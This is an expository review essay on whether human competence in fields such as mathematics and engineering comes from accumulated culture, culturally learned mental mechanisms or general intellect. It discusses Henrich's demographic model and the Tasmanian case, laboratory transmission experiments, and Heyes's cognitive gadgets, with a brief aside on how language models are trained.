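# Accumulated culture, learned ways of thinking and general intellect as explanations of human competence in new domains

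## The question: how people became competent in fields that evolution did not prepare them for

People design bridges, prove theorems and calculate the orbits of comets. Nobody did any of this while the human brain was growing to its present size, so natural selection cannot have shaped abilities specifically for it. Fields this recent are called novel domains, and the standard examples are physics, engineering and mathematics. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have offered two broad kinds of explanation for human competence in them. The first is culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and mental techniques that people have built up over many generations and each newcomer learns from others. The second is a general intellect, a capacity in each person to reason about unfamiliar problems of any kind.

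The puzzle goes back to the first years of evolutionary theory. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, claimed that abstract intelligence had been of no use to ancestral humans and that only intelligent design could explain it. Darwin insisted that evolution was a sufficient explanation. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) sides with Darwin and proposes that people reuse, for abstract subjects, faculties that first evolved for handling physical objects and dealing with one another. Wallace's question needs an answer even if his conclusion is wrong, because selection favours abilities that help their owners to survive and reproduce, and the ability to solve differential equations would not have helped hunter-gatherers do either.

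### The timing

Human brains reached their present size range long before writing or experimental science existed. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used computed tomography to study the inner surface of the braincase in 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. They found that brain size 300,000 years ago already fell within the range of people living today. The oldest specimens, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, had a braincase volume of around 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, estimate that brains stopped expanding roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier. Writing is 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is a little over 200 generations at 25 years each. Experimental science is a few centuries old, or perhaps 16 generations.

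Specialists dispute parts of this chronology. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds a directional increase from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. However, he groups the specimens into 100,000-year intervals, and only the last few cover our own species, so brain size could have levelled off near the end of the period without contradicting the overall trend. Others think that the brain has recently shrunk. DeSilva and colleagues dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once social groups stored knowledge for them. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, re-analysed the same data. More than half of the 987 specimens came from the most recent hundred-year category, and only 23 skulls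 covered the period from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the specimens by century, the decrease disappeared. DeSilva's team has since defended it. The outcome hardly matters for the present question, because growth that ended 10,000 years ago still ended before writing began, and a brain that shrank as mathematics advanced would make human competence in mathematics harder to explain.

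A more serious qualification is that Neubauer and colleagues also found that the braincase, which was still elongated when it reached its modern size, later became rounder. Its shape entered the present-day range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The regions that bulged include the parietal lobe, which is involved in using tools and processing numbers. People have therefore had brains of about the same size for 200,000 years, but it is too strong to claim that they have had the same brain, because skulls provide little evidence of how the brains inside them were wired.

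The argument from timing therefore rests less on the fossils than on how young the new fields are. Heyes (2019) makes this argument about reading in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*. A literate adult has neural mechanisms dedicated to print, but writing is too recent for genetic evolution to have produced them, so something else must account for how well they work. The argument is even stronger for calculus. It rules out a genetic adaptation for the new field itself, but not an older, broader capacity that happens to extend to it, so culture and general intellect both remain possible explanations.

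### The terms

Social learning is learning assisted by contact with other individuals or with things they have made. A child can learn a knot socially by watching a sailor tie it or by picking a finished one apart. Many animals also learn socially, but cumulative culture is rarer. It consists of socially transmitted knowledge and techniques that people have improved over generations, beyond what one person could work out alone. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that people probably invented the wheel, for example, only once, in Eurasia, for carts and pottery, and later builders applied the same idea to mills and clocks.

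Michael Tomasello and his collaborators compared this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. The forward turn is somebody improving a technique, and the catch is others learning the improved version well enough for the next improver to start from there. Techniques would not accumulate among inventive people who never passed on their discoveries, or among perfect copyists who never changed anything. The comparison slightly overstates how secure the gains are, since real populations do lose techniques, particularly when they are small or isolated.

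General intellect is an individual's capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems of any kind, wherever that capacity comes from. For example, a visitor who has never seen a canal lock uses general intellect when they watch a boat go through and work out why the gates must open in a certain order.

General intellect, an all-purpose capacity for reasoning, is different from *g*, the general factor of intelligence research. In 1904 Charles Spearman discovered that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even very different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will on average also be good at copying patterns with blocks. The statistical factor that accounts for these correlations is *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that *g* covers about 40 per cent of the variation in scores when people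 of widely differing ability take a varied set of tests, and that nobody knows what causes it. Because *g* describes differences between people, it would vanish if everyone reasoned equally well, even though people would still have a general intellect. Nor does the existence of *g* show that people have a general intellect, because the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed early on how the correlations could arise without any single underlying ability. A well-established *g* is therefore at most indirect evidence that an all-purpose capacity for reasoning makes people competent in new domains.

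Psychologists also divide ability into crystallised and fluid. *Crystallised ability* is skill with culturally valued knowledge that a person has gained through experience and education, as in a vocabulary test. *Fluid ability* is skill at deliberately solving new problems that earlier knowledge does not settle. The usual example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people look for the rule behind a set of abstract patterns. Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction, and *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (2024) notes that his definitions have hardly changed since. Average scores on vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady into later life, whereas scores on abstract reasoning fall from young or middle adulthood onwards. Some of the largest gains in test scores over the past century came on tests like Raven's, and whatever caused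 them, a century is too short for much genetic change. It would therefore be premature to attribute crystallised ability to culture and fluid ability to the general intellect.

A domain-general mental mechanism works on any material. Learning which actions bring a reward, for example, helps equally with finding food and playing chess. A domain-specific mechanism handles one kind of material, such as the mechanism that turns print into speech. Reading shows that a specialised mechanism can be learned, although many writers have assumed that such mechanisms must be innate. Heyes generalises from this example and argues that general learning mechanisms build the specialised ones during childhood, from information the child gets from other people.

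### Three questions under one name

"What makes humans so clever?" can be a request for any of three things:

1. What distinguishes humans from other apes?
2. Why do people of one era or society solve problems that people of another could not?
3. What happens in the head of the person who takes a new step?

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2009), in *Ratcheting up the ratchet*, argue that chimpanzee traditions vary from group to group but stay within the range of behaviour already open to the species, which they call the zone of latent solutions. Human traditions go beyond that range, and researchers explain this difference between the species in different ways. Heyes thinks that the inherited differences are modest: more tolerance of others, a stronger attraction to faces and voices, and larger capacities for general learning and self-control. Pinker attributes much more to evolved intelligence.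 Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that the brain grew enormously, by some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, but maintain that selection favoured this growth mainly because it helped people learn from others and teach them, and less because it helped individuals solve problems.

The human brain does not explain why one human society has algebra and another does not, since people in both have the same kind of brain. A difference between eras needs a cause that also differs between eras. Henrich and Muthukrishna give number systems as an example. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", and others used parts of the body to count to 12, 17 or 28. Nearly all have now adopted the Hindu-Arabic numerals, with place values and a zero. With tools like these, the two write, elementary-school children solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people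 of earlier societies. It is hard to see how better brains could explain the children's advantage.

To explain how someone takes a new step, we have to explain an event in one mind, or in a few minds working together. Pinker once described invention as what happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Henrich and Muthukrishna quote this remark to reject the view of invention behind it. In their view, new inventions recombine ideas already in circulation, usually in small increments and with a good deal of luck. The two descriptions are less opposed than they sound, because combining ideas may take hard thought even if all of them came from other people.

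A school exercise shows how much the three explanations can differ. A student must find the area under the curve y = x⁵ between x = 0 and x = 1. She knows that to integrate a power, she can raise the exponent by one and divide by the new exponent. This gives x⁶/6, so the area is 1/6, and the whole solution fits on one line.

Archimedes, in the third century BC, solved the corresponding problem for x², or rather an equivalent one, the area that a parabola and a straight line enclose. He drew a triangle inside the region, fitted two smaller triangles into the gaps, then four smaller ones into the gaps that were left, and showed that each round adds a quarter of what the previous round added. If the first triangle has area T, the total is

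T(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4T/3,

and he proved the result by deriving a contradiction from any larger or smaller value. It is a beautiful argument, and it depends on the geometry of the parabola. It gives no method for x⁵. Greek geometers pictured the square of a length as an area and its cube as a solid, and they had no such picture for a fifth power, so Archimedes might have found the student's exercise hard even to state.

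Unlike a chimpanzee, both the student and Archimedes can learn a notation and follow a proof, and they share whatever makes that possible. Her advantage over him comes from symbols and a rule that other people worked out and a teacher passed on. She would have had no rule to apply if she had grown up in Syracuse in his day, and he would presumably have mastered the rule in a week if he had had a modern textbook. But her correct answer is no evidence of how he arrived at his, because he had to take a new step and she did not.

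It is a mistake to use the answer to one question as the answer to another. Inherited technique explains why a student can solve problems that Archimedes could not, but it does not follow that intellect contributes little to mathematics. A factor common to both people cannot explain the difference between them, but both may depend on it completely. No chimpanzee raised among books has learned algebra. It is also a mistake to cite Archimedes' brilliance as the reason ordinary schoolchildren can now do what he could not.

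### The positions

One explanation is that people succeed in new domains chiefly because they inherit accumulated culture, which a whole population, a "collective brain" in Henrich and Muthukrishna's phrase, has stored and improved. A second is that people also acquire from others, through culture, some of the mental mechanisms they think with, which Heyes calls cognitive gadgets. A third is that people reason their way through new problems using a general intellect, and that culture mainly preserves and spreads the results.

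Hardly anyone accepts only one of these explanations. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, allow that humans may be smarter than other creatures, but argue that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out everything needed to survive in even a single habitat. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, count individual learning and creativity among the forces that drive cultural evolution, and add that fairly weak intelligence, exercised by many people over many generations, can outdo any single genius. Heyes's theory relies on general learning mechanisms to explain how her gadgets develop. Researchers disagree about how much each factor explains, and which of the three questions it helps answer.

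The answer matters to people who reason from human history to artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on the written part of human culture. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict human writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the material at billions or trillions of examples. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the answer. If human competence in new domains is mostly inherited from culture, pretraining may pass on a large part of it, and progress beyond the written record may require something like the population of learners that produced it. If that competence comes mostly from individual intellect, the writing contains the results of thought without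 the capacity that produced them, and much depends on whether training can also build that capacity.

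## The view that accumulated culture does the work

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna have made the fullest case for culture as the source of human competence, and they apply it to hunter-gatherers as much as to engineers. Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) illustrates this with a failed expedition. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain took a party of 27 men into the forests of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. His men were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make another, and they failed to make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used routinely. They poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals, and the palm nuts that kept most of them alive damaged their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey team with Cuna canoes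 and guides rescued the rest.

These men had large brains, a common language and every reason to be inventive, and monkeys were thriving in the same forest. The story is good evidence that intelligence cannot quickly replace local knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what intelligence can do with more time, because the Cuna's ancestors must once have been newcomers too, and someone had to find out which plants were safe.

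In Henrich's account, no individual had to discover very much. Infants, children and adults all prefer to copy people who seem skilled, successful or respected. Most copies are a little worse than the original, but occasionally a learner does better than the teacher through a mistake, an experiment or an insight. Others then copy the improvement or combine it with techniques from elsewhere, often without anyone understanding why it works.

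Henrich and Muthukrishna use the idea of a collective brain to predict that innovation depends on the size of a population, how well connected its members are, how accurately they can pass on what they know, and how differently they think. The same person should therefore appear more creative in a large population than in a small one. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite American patent records as support.

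### Why the brain grew

Genetic evolution is a large part of this theory. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, the human brain grew mainly for learning from others and teaching them, even though large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. On this account, once a group has techniques worth learning, good learners leave more offspring. A population of better learners can maintain more techniques, which makes good learning still more valuable. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that longer childhoods and menopause evolved as part of the same process, because there was more and more to learn.

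Henrich dates the beginning of accumulated culture to well over a million years ago and attributes it to a change in ecological conditions rather than a lucky mutation. Genetic changes came afterwards. They include a readiness to trust what others teach over one's own experience, an ability to recognise good teachers, and possibly a specialised aptitude for thinking about how tools work. Colons also became shorter and teeth smaller, because cooking partly broke down food before it was eaten.

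Muthukrishna and his co-workers have simulated brain size and cultural knowledge growing together. A simulation can show that this process is possible, but not that human brains grew this way, and other researchers have emphasised the demands of finding food or outwitting rivals. Even if the cultural brain hypothesis is entirely correct, people could still be very good at reasoning on their own, because a brain can do more than the tasks for which selection favoured it. A memory that evolved to hold recipes can also hold theorems, and someone who can work out what a toolmaker is doing can presumably work out a good deal about a tool alone.

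Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, put more weight on how people live together. Young chimpanzees have little chance to watch skilled adults up close, because dominant animals do not tolerate it. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 adult males using tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer. Hunter-gatherer families live among people they are not related to and move camp every 16 days on average, taking their techniques with them. Migliano and Vinicius conclude that hierarchy limits chimpanzee culture more than any inability to imitate does. That is probably too strong, because chimpanzees raised by people have had patient teachers close by and have not acquired anything like human technology.

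### Henrich's model

The idea that numbers matter can be made exact. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines N people who each have some level of skill at a task such as making nets. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. Every learner identifies the most skilled person and tries to copy them.
2. Most learners fall short. The most likely result is a skill that is lower than the teacher's by an amount α (alpha).
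3. The results scatter around that value, and β (beta) measures how widely. A few learners may surpass the teacher.
4. The best of these learners becomes the teacher of the next generation.

Alpha is large for skills that are hard to copy, and beta is large when learners interpret what they see in very different ways. Henrich models the results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the upper side. If alpha is five times beta, any one learner has only about a 1 in 150 chance of surpassing the teacher, but there is a roughly even chance that at least one of 100 learners will.

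For a Gumbel distribution, the best of N results lies on average β(0.577 + ln N) above the most likely one, where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler. The most likely result is α below the teacher. The best learner should therefore differ from the teacher by −α + β(0.577 + ln N). Since everyone in the next generation copies that learner, the average skill of the population, z̄, changes by the same amount:

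Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for N gives the critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 5, this is e^4.423, or about 83 people. If α/β is 7, it is e^6.423, or about 616. In populations smaller than these, the best learner usually fails to match the old master, and the skill declines from one generation to the next.

| α/β | Chance that one learner surpasses the teacher | Learners needed to maintain the skill |
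|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 227 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |

Each step down the table multiplies the number of people by about 2.7, so a skill that is only slightly harder to copy needs a much larger population. But ten times as many learners add only 2.3β to the gain per generation, because the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Copying errors are also useful in this formula, because if every copy were equally good, the next generation would have no better one to select.

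The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that everyone can recognise the most skilled person and has access to them, and that alpha and beta are the same for beginners and masters and in small and large populations. N counts the people who learn from one another, which may be many more than live in one community. The model places skill on a single scale, so it does not include recombination. Henrich also assumes that the typical learner does not improve on the teacher by thinking. He allows that learners can do so with simple skills, but argues that within a few generations a group will have adopted all the improvements that are easy to find.

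Henrich also assumes that all human populations have the same mental abilities. His model therefore cannot measure what those abilities contribute, which matters in the dispute with those who credit a general intellect. Both α and β depend partly on the learners' minds. People who understand what they are copying should lose less of it, and by the formula, reducing α by 2.3β has the same effect as a tenfold increase in population. Human intelligence might contribute mainly by keeping α small.

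### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' toolkit consisted of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

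Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian record at about the same time. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer.

Henrich reckons that about 800 of the estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact would have been learning any given skill. Under the formula with N = 800, skills with α/β above about 7.3 decline and easier ones improve, which would explain why stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared. However, nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian skill, so the agreement is only qualitative.

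Some archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians had no use for what they gave up, because grease kept out the cold better than clothing, or seals were better food than fish. In response, Henrich compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but harsher climate and had sewn clothing, barbed spears, nets, and bows with bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. The Ona and Yahgan also had contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with anyone, and they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology among 23 foraging groups. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the cold made these tools useless, but it does not show that they disappeared because there were too few learners.

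The losses themselves are in dispute. The archaeologist Everett Bassett proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, accept only one definite loss, bone points, which people made by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are surely harder to make. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the reverse of what the model predicts.

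In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues leave a full discussion of Tasmania to another paper, but object that a tool should be considered together with the whole set of techniques to which it belongs. A bone point is easy to make, but a cold-weather cloak made with it may not be. This is plausible, since wear on similar tools elsewhere suggests that people used some of them to make clothes. It also moves the argument from bone points that archaeologists have found to clothing that has not survived. Tasmania is compatible with the model but is a poor test of it, because it is only one island, the losses are contested and two parameters are unknown.

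### Does population size explain the record?

Oceania offers more cases to compare, because its islands vary greatly in population and the sea restricts contact between them. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing technology in ten island societies around the time of early European contact. The larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Among the islands between these extremes, the relationship is loose. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43, and the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000, had 19.

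Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that weighed population size against at least one other possible influence, such as how risky the environment was or how often people moved. Kline and Boyd's study and another, of 45 small-scale food-producing societies, supported an effect of population size. The other six did not, and four of those found that only environmental risk was related to complexity. Vaesen and colleagues suspect that the two positive results have a different cause. Larger societies tend to have specialists, and a full-time carpenter gets more practice than someone who must also fish and farm. Neither positive study controlled for specialization.

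Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They write that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test, which would leave perhaps three independent negative results against two positive ones. Their main objection is that these studies used census figures. A band of 500 that trades and intermarries with its neighbours may be learning from thousands of people, and the theory concerns that larger group. That is correct, but it makes the theory difficult to refute. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* (2012) cites the anthropologist Dwight Read's objection that some small populations have very complex technology. Unless somebody measures contact between populations independently, anyone could answer him by supposing that these small populations had enough of it. Islands come closest to solving this problem,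 but the study includes only ten.

The two sides also disagree about whom people copy. Ethnographers have often reported that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, and in Vaesen's simulations population size has no effect if everyone copies only a parent or only the majority. Henrich and colleagues answer that people learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better. The Aka of central Africa, for instance, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters. The crossbow arrived recently, so somebody must have brought it in. Henrich calculates that adding parental teaching to the model slows change but doesn't alter the critical population, provided that learners sometimes copy the best person. The evidence for two stages is fairly good, and it weakens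 this objection considerably.

One of the critics, Vaesen (2012), had earlier tested the model himself in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. He used more cautious assumptions and found that the model "largely withstands" them, but that a related model by Adam Powell and colleagues, which attributes the flowering of technology in the late Stone Age to population growth, does not. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) explain that they had never denied that population size matters to cultural evolution, and that they were objecting to its use to explain the archaeological record. On that narrower point their argument is the stronger one so far, because nobody has good figures for how many people were learning from one another in the Stone Age.

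Living craftspeople are better subjects for testing the model. Henrich and colleagues describe Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes, and Bell used them to estimate the model's parameters, alpha and beta. His estimates suggested that the skill could easily decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had already lost the technique once, after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. They could do this only because the specimen had survived and people could work out from it how it was made.

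### Laboratory tests

Experiments can control factors, such as group size, that archaeologists have to guess. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. After each attempt, players could see how well the others had done and choose whom to learn from. Larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to retain both. Small groups tended to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the net for good. Henrich and colleagues regard this as a demonstration of the Tasmanian effect. The result also answers one objection to the model, because group size mattered even though players did not always copy the best person.

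Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in two experiments published in 2014. Each ran for ten "generations" of participants, with each generation learning from the one before. In the first experiment, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Performance improved steadily over the generations when participants could learn from five predecessors, and did not improve when they had only one. The second experiment began with people trained to tie a set of knots. Skill fell in both conditions, but faster with one teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, participants with five teachers all did better than those with one. They had also combined what they learned from several people, which the model does not require.

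Because the experimenters decide who gets more teachers, these results are more direct evidence of cause than a correlation among islands. They also show how quickly a skill can decay when each person has only one chance to learn it. But one person with a good manual could learn to edit the picture or tie the knots in an afternoon, so even ten generations in a laboratory do not reach the kind of technique that is supposed to be beyond any individual. The participants also cannot practise for years or consult specialists. In Henrich's formula, moving from 2 players to 16 has the same effect as moving from 800 to 6,400, but experimenters cannot check in a laboratory whether the formula still holds among thousands. Even on a small scale, the effect does not always appear. In 2010, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no benefit from larger groups when participants made paper aeroplanes.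 Henrich and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. This fits the model, since a small group can sustain an easy skill, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

A more basic limitation is that larger groups should do better whether improvements come from luck or from thought. A group of 16 is more likely than a group of 2 to make a fortunate slip, and also more likely to include someone who works out how the net should go together. The experiments support the claim that group size and connections between members affect how much a group accumulates, but they show almost nothing about what each member contributes.

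A group can do worse when its members are more connected. In 2016 Derex and Boyd compared groups of equal size in a computer task that had several routes to a good solution, and in which the best solutions combined products from different routes. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while in others the players were only partly connected. The fully connected players quickly copied whoever was ahead, so they all followed the same route. The partly connected groups kept more routes open and eventually combined them into solutions that no fully connected group found. The experimenters designed the task to reward this, and it is unknown how many real problems have the same structure.

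Henrich and Muthukrishna think that in the car industry, copying a successful design stopped people from improving an alternative. More than a third of the cars produced in America in 1900 were electric. In 1908 Henry Ford introduced the Model T, which was cheaper and could travel further, and electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century. A less connected market might have gone on improving them. But they needed much better batteries, and it is hard to say whether progress stalled because everyone had copied Ford or because nobody yet knew how to make such batteries.

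## The view that ways of thinking are themselves inherited through culture

Henrich's model shows how a population might keep or lose a skill, but it takes the learners' minds as given. Heyes, a psychologist, argues that culture also builds part of those minds. She compares beliefs, tools and practices to grist, and the mental mechanisms that process them to mills. Researchers who study cultural evolution have mostly explained how people inherit the grist. Heyes thinks people also inherit many of the mills through culture, including the abilities to imitate, to use language and to work out what someone else is thinking. She calls these inherited mechanisms cognitive gadgets.

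Children learn facts from other people, such as that a certain mushroom is poisonous. They also learn ways of processing information, such as reading, which lets them understand sentences that nobody has ever shown them. If reasoning is partly learned in this way too, then an adult's general intellect is partly inherited through culture, and culture and intellect are not wholly separate explanations of human competence.

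Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, object that others had already made similar claims. Tomasello, for example, wrote in 2014 that the human readiness to share goals and attention changed how people think about the entire world, not only about one another. Heyes's theory is more distinctive in how little it attributes to genes.

### The starter kit

Heyes calls the genetic contribution a starter kit and thinks it closely resembles a chimpanzee's, with a few modest differences. She thinks people became more tolerant and came to enjoy company more. As evidence of greater tolerance, she notes that human skulls have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years, which suggests that male hormones became less active. Babies are attracted to faces and voices from birth. They turn their heads for longer to follow three dark blobs arranged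 like a face than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch.

The rest of the kit consists of general abilities. One is associative learning, or picking up which events go together. Every group of animals that researchers have tested can do this, but humans probably do it faster and keep track of more associations at once. Another is executive control, which includes holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between tasks. Heyes has since found it plausible that culture accounts for much of the human advantage in executive control. The kit puts a baby close to people who know things, directs its attention to them and makes learning quick, but it doesn't equip the baby for any particular subject.

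Nichols and colleagues think that Heyes neglects joint attention, in which a baby and an adult attend to something together. She does explain how babies might learn to follow an adult's gaze. Babies prefer to look at faces, and when they look where an adult is looking, they often find something interesting, so ordinary learning from reward could create the habit. But a baby who follows an adult's gaze is not yet sharing attention with the adult, and the theory also needs to explain shared attention.

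### Selection, and a test for gadgets

The term "cultural evolution" has three senses, each stronger than the last. In the historical sense, it means only that a group's habits change over time. The populational sense adds that these changes are the sum of many instances of one person learning from another. In the selectionist sense, cultural traits vary, some variants spread at the expense of others, and learners preserve the ones that spread, so culture can produce well-adapted traits much as natural selection does.

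Heyes adopts the selectionist sense because she wants to explain why human mental mechanisms work well. A trait can come to suit its task through genetic selection, deliberate design or cultural selection. She thinks the evidence is against genes being the main source of the mechanisms she studies, and nobody deliberately designed imitation, so she concludes that cultural selection must have shaped it.

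Heyes works out what genes contribute to a mechanism by asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to build it. Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument held that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar they end up with, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Heyes takes poverty as a sign of genetic inheritance and "wealth", meaning enough information, as a sign of learning. If the ability also varies with what earlier people have handed down, such as the vocabulary of the local language, she attributes it to culture.

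The test is better at ruling gadgets out than at establishing them. If the information is missing, learning cannot be the whole explanation. If the information is there, the child could have learned without an innate head start, but she might still have had one.

### Imitation

Imitation, which Heyes has studied for decades, is her best-developed case. She uses the word narrowly, to mean moving the parts of one's body in the same way as another person. For example, a small boy who sees men walking with their hands clasped behind their backs may do the same. He can see their hands but only feel his own, so psychologists ask how he knows which movement will match. They call this the correspondence problem.

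In the 1970s Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborn babies copy facial expressions and hand movements, and they later proposed an innate device that represents seen and felt movements in a common form. Heyes objects that this explanation only names something that solves the problem, without describing how it does so. Her alternative, the associative sequence learning model, works as follows:

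1. A baby closes her hand and watches it close. The command to the muscles and the sight of the movement occur together so often that each comes to activate the other.
2. She cannot see her own eyebrows rise, but she may see the movement when an adult copies her expression, or when she looks in a mirror. Dancing or exercising in time with others provides similar experience for the whole body.
3. Once she has these links, the sight of someone else's movement activates the command for her own, and she can imitate it if she wants to.
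4. She copies unfamiliar movements by putting familiar units into a new order, much as a speaker makes a new sentence from known words.

In this account, people imitate better than other animals mainly because they grow up with more experience of mirrors, games, dances and being copied by adults, all of which culture provides.

Experiments on adults support the model. People do not usually imitate robots, but after a short training period in which they made movements while watching a robot make matching ones, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. Other training has weakened or reversed imitation. In other experiments, people watched a demonstrator press a complicated sequence of keys. They could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions as the demonstrator's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs, as expected if experience links the sight of a movement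 to particular parts of the body. A mechanism that represented the general form of a movement should have allowed them to do better with crossed hands or thumbs.

These are laboratory results with adults, who had been imitating for years. They show that experience can alter imitation, but Heyes acknowledges that using them to explain how children learn to imitate is an inference to the best explanation. Andrew Whiten, in a published comment on her work, doubts that children get the necessary experience. He argues that parents spend most of their time feeding, changing and cooking, not copying their toddlers, and that a mirror would do little to teach a boy to clasp his hands behind his back. Heyes replies that evidence for her model is accumulating, but agrees that more information about children's everyday lives would be valuable.

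Evidence that newborn babies can imitate would count against Heyes's model, because newborns have had almost no chance to learn. A large 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed babies over time, tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any of them. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of her book, gives a simpler explanation for the best-known earlier result: babies stick out their tongues when they are excited, and a nearby face with its tongue out excites them. Meltzoff and his colleagues were still defending newborn imitation in print in 2018. Brown's *Is cultural evolution always fast?* reports that a later meta-analysis of many independent studies found no clear positive evidence for it, but could not rule out that the methods were at fault.

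Evidence from newborn monkeys is also disputed. Elizabeth Simpson and colleagues reported in 2016 that some of them smacked their lips more after seeing a person do so than after seeing a coloured disc rotate. But Heyes points out in *Testing cognitive gadgets* (2019) that the study measured only one gesture. To demonstrate imitation, researchers must test at least two gestures and show that each one makes the matching response more likely than the other gesture does. The monkeys had also been without their mothers since birth, and lonely infants might smack their lips at any friendly face.

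There is now fairly strong evidence that newborns do not imitate. The ability could still develop later without learning, but the robot and keyboard experiments make learning the better explanation. It is less clear how much of that learning requires culture, because a baby can watch her own hand without anyone's help. Imitation is also limited as an explanation of technology. Heyes and Whiten agree that copying the exact form of body movements matters mainly for gestures and rituals, and much less for practical skills.

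### Reading, mindreading and language

Reading is the clearest example of a gadget, and it shows that some common arguments for innateness are unreliable. Although reading is learned, it has specialised brain areas, and people can inherit a tendency to dyslexia, a reading disorder. Researchers have cited similar facts as evidence that mindreading, the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others, is innate.

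Heyes thinks that children learn mindreading largely through conversation. Her best evidence comes from Nicaraguan Sign Language, which had very few words for mental states in its early years. Deaf people who learned the language then were less likely to pass a false-belief test than those who learned it later, when it had more such words. The test requires understanding that someone can act on a mistaken belief. The earlier learners were ten years older, so they should have done better if people worked out how minds operate by examining their own thoughts or observing others.

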